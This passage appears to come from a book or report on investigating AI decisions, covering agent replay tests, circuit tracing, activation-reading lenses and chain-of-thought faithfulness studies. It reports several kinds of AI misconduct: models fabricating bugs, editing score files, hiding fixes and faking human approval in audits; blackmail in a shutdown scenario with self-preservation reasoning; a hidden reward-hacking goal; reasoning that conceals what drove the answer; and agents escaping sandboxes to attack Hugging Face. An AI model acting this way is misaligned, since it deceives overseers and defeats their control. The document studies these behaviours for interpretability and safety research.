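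The study covers one old version of AppWorld, with cases chosen to explain how hidden state works, not to measure how common it is. Still, the cases show that an engineer has to choose checks that suit what will happen after the restart.

### Secrets in the recording

The same tokens are also a security risk, because anyone who can read a recording may be able to use a token that is still valid. Prompts and tool results often contain personal data as well. Chawla and Koul's software therefore removes secrets before it stores anything. However, automatic removal is unreliable. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords, personal data and the kind of login token used in AppWorld among what the recorder's pattern scanner can miss.

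Removing sensitive data can also damage the replay. If software replaced every token with the same placeholder, the record would no longer show whether two tokens were equal, and the outcome for the playlist depended on that. Using a different placeholder for each distinct token would preserve that information without revealing the tokens. Storing only a hash of a tool's result protects the content better, but the software then has nothing to return when the replay needs that result. An operator who wants to replay sensitive cases has to keep some sensitive data, and should restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

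### The same decision by a different route

If the model runs live, an engineer also has to decide which parts of its behaviour should match. *Replayable Financial Agents* analyses 2,957 recorded runs on two kinds of invented financial cases, suspicious transactions and faulty data. It compares the final decisions, the tools the agent used, and the order in which it used them. A case counts as matching only if all its trials agree.

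| Model and task | Trials per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, suspicious transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, suspicious transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, suspicious transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing only decisions would make the agent in the first row look fairly consistent, although it usually investigated the same case in different ways. In the second row, the agent always used the same tools but often changed their order or repeated some of them, which may be harmless if the lookups don't depend on each other. In three cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions, so comparing only tool use would also miss differences.

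These percentages depend on the number of trials. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent trials will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. Claude's rates are based on three trials and would probably be lower with eight.

The records also have gaps. When the program could not find a decision in an answer about faulty data, it entered "quarantine" by default and did not record that it had done so. So the agent that appeared to quarantine a negative trade price three times may not have chosen that label each time. The logs also don't consistently include the tools' arguments and results, so an agent may have looked up different customers in two runs with matching tool sequences. A language model without tools scored 100% on both tool measures because it called no tools in any trial.

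### Turning an incident into a test

Programmers run *regression tests* after every change to the code to check that known faults haven't returned. Chawla and Koul build such tests for agents from recorded incidents, using a method they call *cut-point replay*. They record every call to a model or tool and every decision about where the run goes next. In the test, the developer chooses which of these calls and decisions run live with new code, and the software uses the recorded results for the rest.

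In one incident, a request concerned shares worth about $1,000, but the trading tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developers then added a limit to the tool. The test takes the model's original order from the record and passes it to the current version of the tool. It fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. A test that took every result from the record would report the $190,000 sale in both cases, because it would never run the tool.

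Chawla and Koul created six incidents of this kind, including a refund for the wrong amount and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test failed with the faulty tool, passed with the repaired one and passed after a harmless edit. They then automatically made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". These tests caught 51, while tests that served everything from the record caught none.

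Of the 141 changes that the tests missed, 110 could not have affected the outcome for the recorded input, and the other 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of them let the recorded unsafe action through. This is good evidence that the tests catch a repeat of the exact incident, but little evidence that they catch similar ones. For example, if a later change raised the trading limit from $5,000 to $50,000, a test with a $190,000 order would still pass.

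The models in these tests were simulated, every agent had only three steps, and the researchers wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests together. Twenty identical replays of the suite therefore show that the software works as designed, but they don't show that it can handle a hosted model. Recording took about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

Running a tool live reintroduces the difficulties described earlier. Chawla and Koul advise developers to run destructive tools in an isolated environment, since a test of the file-deletion incident might otherwise delete a file. A tool that reads a clock or a database can also return a different result even if its code hasn't changed. And because the test takes the faulty order from the record, it can't show whether the current model would still issue that order.

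## Tracing one answer through a language model's internal activations

Re-running an agent with a changed input shows which inputs matter, but not how the model processes them. That processing takes place in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Anyone with the weights can obtain all the activations, either by storing them during the run or by re-executing the run exactly. They are harder to understand than to obtain, because each is an unlabeled number such as 0.37, whereas Uber's log contained words such as "bicycle".

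In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing how these numbers lead to a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

### Replacing neurons with features

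A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a network of artificial neurons then processes the information at each position. Examining the neurons one by one reveals little, because many respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

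The researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the output of the neurons using *features*. A feature is an artificial unit that is usually inactive and, ideally, responds to one recognisable concept. The training penalises inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. For example, the features they label "Texas" include one that responds to Texan law and government.

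A feature in this kind of transcoder can contribute to the output of every later layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the same design, explains that transcoders limited to one layer each tend to learn the same concept again in layer after layer, which fills the trace with duplicates. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer design and 3.7 without it. However, if the model does process a concept in several stages, the shorter path hides them.

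Replacing the neurons with the features produces a *replacement model*, which only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, the features did not reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output, on the researchers' normalised measure.

### How the graph is built

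To study a single answer, the researchers correct the replacement model for that prompt. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity, they add an *error node* that supplies the difference. They also copy the original attention patterns, which determine where each position gets information from. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original.

An *attribution graph* shows how the corrected version arrives at this output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. Each edge measures the direct effect of one node on another:

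effect = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the effects on a feature add up. The following invented numbers show the inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| error node | | | 0.4 |
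| total | | | 4.0 |

The feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold. Half of the total comes from "Texas", and a tenth comes from an error node, a source that nobody can interpret. Error nodes therefore show how incomplete an explanation is. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

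Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software *prunes* it, keeping the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains evidence that it both works out that Dallas is in Texas before finding the capital and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

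The researchers tested the graph by changing activations in the original Haiku while it processed the sentence. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then ran the Dallas sentence with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" features activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

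This swap is a counterfactual replay inside the model, with the same prompt and weights but one intermediate state changed. It is stronger evidence than the graph because it tests a specific prediction from the graph on the original model. The graph itself describes the replacement model, which can give the right answer by a different mechanism, just as the invented lender's false formula gave one applicant the right score of 0.62 while ignoring her tenure. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

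Interventions have weaknesses too. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Some internal effects follow automatically from the way the software applies the change, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's answer. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they compared whole replacement models with the originals, the effects of a change were fairly similar one layer later but diverged significantly over further layers.

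Another possible explanation for the swap's result is that the "Texas" features already contain the answer "Austin" and the "California" features already contain "Sacramento". In that case, the researchers would have replaced one stored answer with another, and there would be no second step of reasoning. Anthropic researchers tested this possibility in 2026 on similar questions.

### A sum and the model's account of it

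For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. One estimates that the result is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and computes the last digit of the result, 5. Together they give 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model wrote 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model wrote 91. The experiments therefore support the view that the model uses separate paths for the size and the last digit, but they do not support a precise account of how each path works.

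When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers graphed how it produced 95 in that conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. If a lender asks a language model why it refused an applicant, the reply may likewise describe how people usually justify refusals. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers needs separate tests.

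### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. When the method works, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to check it with interventions. Each graph explains only one token. An investigator with a refusal letter of several hundred words would have to choose a few tokens to study, and could easily choose the wrong ones.

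The method's largest gap concerns attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years as options. It correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the letter B back to the option labelled B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found features that seem to mark the correct option. A lender that asked a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" might get a graph that traces the answer to the option's letter without showing why the model chose it.

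The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can affect the answer. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. The researchers found that his name had weakly activated features for known people and answers. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names, because a graph of the wrong answer alone would not have shown the inactive "can't answer" features.

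Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against using the method to certify a model as safe. If an audit finds no problem, there is still a significant chance that it missed one. Outsiders can make their own graphs and interventions with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, but only for models with a trained transcoder. They can't use it on a closed model such as Haiku, whose activations only the developer can access.

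### Reading activations as single words

A newer method from Anthropic gives quicker but less detailed results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*, which turns the activations at one position and layer into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the model's later output. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J. The reading is then

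word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of activations, norm rescales it, and W is the model's table for converting its final activations into scores for words. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activations would make the model more likely to write, immediately or later, on average across many contexts.

One test prompt asks for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's reading. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test with 50 prompts that each required an unstated step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the other cases, the model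 may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the component for "spider" might simply contain the answer 8. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers directly should take effect in the same layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer.

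In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap correctly changed all three answers, which a stored answer to one question could not explain. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. These results make it more plausible that the model in the Dallas example did take a second step, though they come from different models and a different method.

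A word in a reading shows that the model represented a concept, but not that its decision depended on it. In an experiment with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

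If the lens doesn't show a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activations. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. The components it identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, compares these representations with the thoughts that people can consciously access. The comparison comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but an investigator can use the readings without accepting it. The independent article *J-Space* describes reproducing a small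 example on an open model.

### Incidents from safety audits

Developers often publish a *system card* describing a new model's abilities and safety test results. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to an incident from the system card for Opus 4.5. The model had searched for recent research on the inner workings of AI models, and the auditor had returned fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its team in this field. The model ignored these results and reported invented research progress instead.

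The reading of the model's activations within those results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model left the results out because it had identified them as an attempt to manipulate it. Someone who saw only the transcript might think the model had overlooked them.

They also examined four incidents from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

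| What the model did | Words in the readings |
|---|---|
| failed to find a software bug, then added a made-up one to present as a discovery | panic, fake |
| edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and did not disclose it | hiding, secret |
| had a second agent approve its action and presented this as human approval | fake, fraud, unsafe |

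A person still has to decide what these words refer to, even though they seem to reveal what the model was doing. In the third incident, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned the wrong result, so it could not have been a reaction to that result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. "Fake" is particularly ambiguous because it could refer to the model's own fabrication, to false information from someone else, or to the whole situation being a test.

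An intervention can help decide between such interpretations. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that learned it would be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. The readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the components for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This supports the view that the words referred to the test, and shows that recognising the test had restrained the model somewhat. In most runs, the model still refused to blackmail the executive on ethical grounds.

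Gurnee and colleagues report such a removal for only one of the six scenarios they took from audits of released models. The readings for the other five, including all four in the table, are hypotheses that fit the transcript.

Researchers can also test the lens on models with an implanted goal, because they already know what the goal is. One such model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readings of this model even on unrelated prompts such as simple sums, but never in its readings of a comparison model without the hidden goal. This is good evidence that the lens can detect such a goal. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to notice them among the many others in each reading.

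The same approach can track changes between versions of a model. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to four versions of another model and counted words such as "trick" and "secretly" in the readings. These words were essentially absent in the original version, became common after training on texts about cheating in coding tasks, increased after the model had practised such tasks, and declined after safety training. A developer could similarly run a fixed set of prompts on each new version and compare its intermediate states, as well as its answers, with a saved baseline.

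### Explanations in whole sentences

Other tools describe activations in full sentences, which are easier to understand but harder to verify. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model's prompt contains the activations, in reserved places, and a question in ordinary language. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the activations.

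Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder*, which works without such questions. One model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the developers tested the method on three Anthropic models and found the explanations readable and informative. But the explanations also made false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these claims less frequent.

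In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. If the first model wrote "a passage about Paris" for every activation that represents Texas, and the second learned to turn that phrase back into the Texas activation, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the explanation was false.

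Some experimental evidence supports this criticism. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev in which explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high rate mostly confirmed that the reconstruction worked, not that the explanations were good.

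The paper also cites Anurin, who found that publicly released autoencoders largely summarise the model's input and often invent quotations from it. Another model could still use one model's explanations for reconstruction, with a loss equivalent to 20 to 60% of the benefit of part of the training. This partly answers Šekrst and Geld, since a purely private code would not work for a different model. But a summary of the input has limited use for an investigator who already has the prompt and wants to know how the model used it.

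According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the method's developers themselves warn that nothing in the training objective forces an explanation to be faithful. The paper evaluates each claim in an explanation separately, and proposes training the model under study so that information can be decoded from its activations more reliably. That could make future models easier to inspect, but it can't be used to explain decisions that earlier models have already made.

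Activation oracles can also fail to report concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could not put certain concepts into words after further training. Oracles also give no measure of confidence in their answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate directly gave the most accurate answers and best separated correct from incorrect ones.

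Someone investigating the lender's refusal could use this approach to ask whether the model had treated the tenure of 0.5 as a default or as the applicant's own answer. Even a confident reply would not show that this treatment caused the refusal. To test that, the investigator would have to change the corresponding activations and see whether the application was still refused.

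## Testing which steps of a model's written reasoning mattered

Activations are hard to read, but many models also write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. This chain of thought can run to hundreds of sentences. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition, which came after the result. But the model may also have settled on the answer earlier, or relied on something it never wrote down.

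Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Reading a chain of thought isn't enough to establish that it is faithful. If the lender's model writes that an applicant seems to have changed jobs recently and then refuses her, it might have refused her without that sentence too. To test this, a researcher can generate the rest of the reasoning many times with the sentence and many times without it, then compare the decisions.

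### Cutting the reasoning at a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this method on maths problems. To test a sentence S, they keep everything before it and have the model write a new sentence in its place and finish the reasoning, repeating this 100 times. They also let the model continue 100 times from just after S. The final answers form two distributions, one with S and one without.

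If the new sentence makes the same point as S, the continuation reveals little about what happens without S. The researchers therefore use software to compare the meanings of the two sentences, and count only the continuations in which they differ enough. The *counterfactual importance* of S is

importance(S) = D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P is the distribution of answers without S, and Q is the distribution with S. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more.

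Suppose the sentence about the applicant's job produces these invented results.

| Continuations | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| with the sentence | 100 | 85 |
| without it, and the new sentence makes a different point | 60 | 24 |
| without it, but the new sentence makes the same point | 40 | 34 |

The refusal rate is 85% with the sentence and 40% when the model makes a different point, so the sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.85) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.15) = 0.53. If the researcher also counted the 40 repetitions, the rate without the sentence would be 58% and the importance only 0.21.

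In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise this measure because it doesn't show whether a sentence made the original answer more or less likely. It can also rise when probability moves between answers that are irrelevant to the question, and if the model nearly always repeats the point, few continuations remain to calculate it from. Du, Hoyle and colleagues instead take the share of continuations that reach the original answer when started just after the sentence, and subtract the share that reach it when started just before. In the example, this gives 0.85 − 0.58 = 0.27, so the sentence made a refusal 27 percentage points more likely. This difference is easier to interpret for a decision with two outcomes.

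### Turning points in maths problems

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This range matters because no sentence can appear to affect the answer if the model always gives the same one. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem, for a total of 20 chains averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reversed an earlier step had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

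In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits except the first 6, which is written as 110 without a leading zero. The model at first works towards 20, which counts four binary digits for every 6, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply.

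An older test interrupts the model at each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This test doesn't detect the influence of sentence 13, because at that point the model has planned the conversion but not done it. Calculations score highest on this test because they supply the numbers. The plan scores higher with resampling because it makes those calculations likely to happen.

Du and colleagues examined many more chains, using 180 problems and three small Qwen models. They generated 50 continuations at each step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. When that model's answer was wrong, the step that stated the answer was consequential more often than any other. This suggests that the model often produced a wrong answer at the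 end instead of working towards it.

These steps are hard to recognise by reading. In one chain, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. The second time, it checked one point's coordinates and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Even the best model scored only a sixth to a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when the answer was right. The comparison covered only maths problems and included no human readers, but a reviewer who marks the decisive sentence in a refusal should still treat the choice as a guess until someone has tested it.

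### Stated reasons for blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to misbehaviour, using a blackmail scenario like the one in which Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant. For each of four open models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

Some of these chains state that the model's survival matters more than ethics. A reader would probably cite such a sentence as the model's motive. Testing this is complicated because a model may restate an idea after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept replacing sentences until the idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of replacements its *resilience*. They then looked only at continuations in which the idea never returned.

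Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements, and their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, that is a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The self-preservation statements therefore look more like justifications than causes. Macar and colleagues call this only a null finding, because a model could pursue its survival without writing about it.

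They also compared two ways of changing a chain. Sentences written by hand to express doubt or ethical concern had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit its reasoning. An investigator who inserts their own sentence and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the idea is irrelevant.

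### Causes that the text leaves out

Resampling a sentence can't directly test a cause that the model never mentions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such causes by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. If a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains that left out the hint were typically longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain is not necessarily more complete.

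Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The table shows how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in those cases, for five of the six kinds of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| the model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
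| a professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| the grading software expects this answer | 77.7% |
| someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young suggests its rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the criterion for an acknowledgement was broader, and the provider may have updated the model.

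The overall rate depends heavily on how the chains are classified. For the same cases, one method gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) also reports that one Qwen model ranked first under one method and seventh under the other. Rates from different studies therefore can't show whether newer models disclose more than older ones. Each model also answered each question only once without a hint. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, so some of the switches may have happened by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to disclose.

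An operator who stores only a model's final answers would lose most of the references to the hint. A keyword search found such references in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Models also leave out what caused their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were not entirely faithful either.

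### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint can still have led to the answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a hint, given as a professor's supposed opinion, made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer it suggested. For each question, they took one chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint and the first part of that chain, and let it continue 100 times.

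The more of the chain of thought Macar and colleagues included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint. They call this *nudged reasoning*, in which the text leads the model to the answer but doesn't mention the hint's influence.

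Du and colleagues got a different result with 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of the chains contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first experiment, because Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could lead every new continuation to the same verdict. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, which let them measure the effect of the reasoning text by itself.

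The same approach can reveal bias in decisions about people. Macar and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide whether to invite candidates to a job interview, and changed only the name on each of eight CVs to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention these characteristics in their reasoning. The researchers generated 500 reasoning chains for each version of a CV and grouped similar sentences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, strongly reduced the chance of an interview.

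Changing the name changed how often some of these remarks appeared. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. Reading one candidate's chain of thought would not have revealed this pattern.

A sentence announcing that the answer is no is followed by a rejection 99% of the time, but it has almost no effect of its own because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision. Counting which sentences precede a rejection would therefore have been misleading.

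### Telling the two cases apart

One position is that written reasoning is good evidence when the task requires the model to reason in writing. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The experiments by Du and colleagues fit this view, since the models' chains almost always contained a consequential step on competition problems and did so less often on easier ones. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can help people detect unsafe behaviour even if it doesn't reproduce everything inside the model.

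The opposing view is that a chain of thought can give an account that did not drive the answer, as with the statements about survival in the blackmail experiment. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) also found evidence for this in activations. On easy questions, simple classifiers could predict a model's answer from its activations well before its text revealed it, while on hard questions their accuracy rose gradually.

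Both positions can be right, because they describe different decisions. Written reasoning is also more useful for some models than for others. In its September *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside researchers fear other companies will go further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

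For a single decision, an investigator can combine resampling with the older test of making the model answer immediately. The table shows both applied to the sentence before the lender's refusal.

| Continuations without the sentence | Immediate answers at the same point | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| far fewer refusals | any | the sentence contributed to the refusal |
| about as many refusals | almost always a refusal | the model had already settled on a refusal |
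| about as many refusals | no consistent answer | the model needed to reason further, but other wording would have led to the same result |

The second test, in which the model answers immediately, is necessary because resampling lets the model redo its reasoning. With resampling alone, an essential calculation may appear to have no effect because the model repeats it in every continuation.

Neither test shows whether the sentence is true or why the model wrote it. If the model inferred a recent job change because the program had filled in a tenure of 0.5, the investigator also has to correct the tenure and run the whole decision again. To test a suspected cause that the text doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, the investigator likewise has to change the name and compare many runs.

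### What resampling costs

The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens, and a continuation from a random point adds about half that many. Each sentence needs only 100 continuations, because those from just after one sentence also serve as those from just before the next. A full analysis of a 144-sentence chain therefore takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times as many as the original chain. Macar and colleagues name this amount of computation as the method's main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

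An investigator who already suspects a particular sentence needs far fewer tokens. If the sentence is halfway through the chain, generating 100 continuations with it and 100 without it takes about 420,000 tokens. Fewer continuations would make the result unreliable. In the lender's case, with 100 continuations on each side, the difference of 27 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 20 on each side, the margin would be about 27 points, as large as the difference.

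If the investigator doesn't suspect a particular sentence, they could test every twelfth one and then examine the stretch where the refusal rate changes most. This would take about a sixth of the work of testing every sentence, but it could miss two sentences in the same stretch whose effects cancel out.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation than full resampling. It deletes one sentence at a time and has the model calculate how probable the rest of the original text is without it. The model only processes existing text, which is faster than generating new text. For a chain of average length, it processes roughly 600,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the number for full resampling. The result shows how strongly the later text depends on a sentence, but not whether the model would have reached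 a different decision without it. An investigator could use this method to find sentences that are likely to matter and then resample only those.

Resampling requires the saved chain of thought and the original model, which must be able to continue a partial text, but not access to activations. A customer of a closed model depends on the provider for both the chain of thought and the model. After an incident involving many agents, investigators can resample only a few decisions and have to rely on reading for the rest.

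## The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes designed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use.

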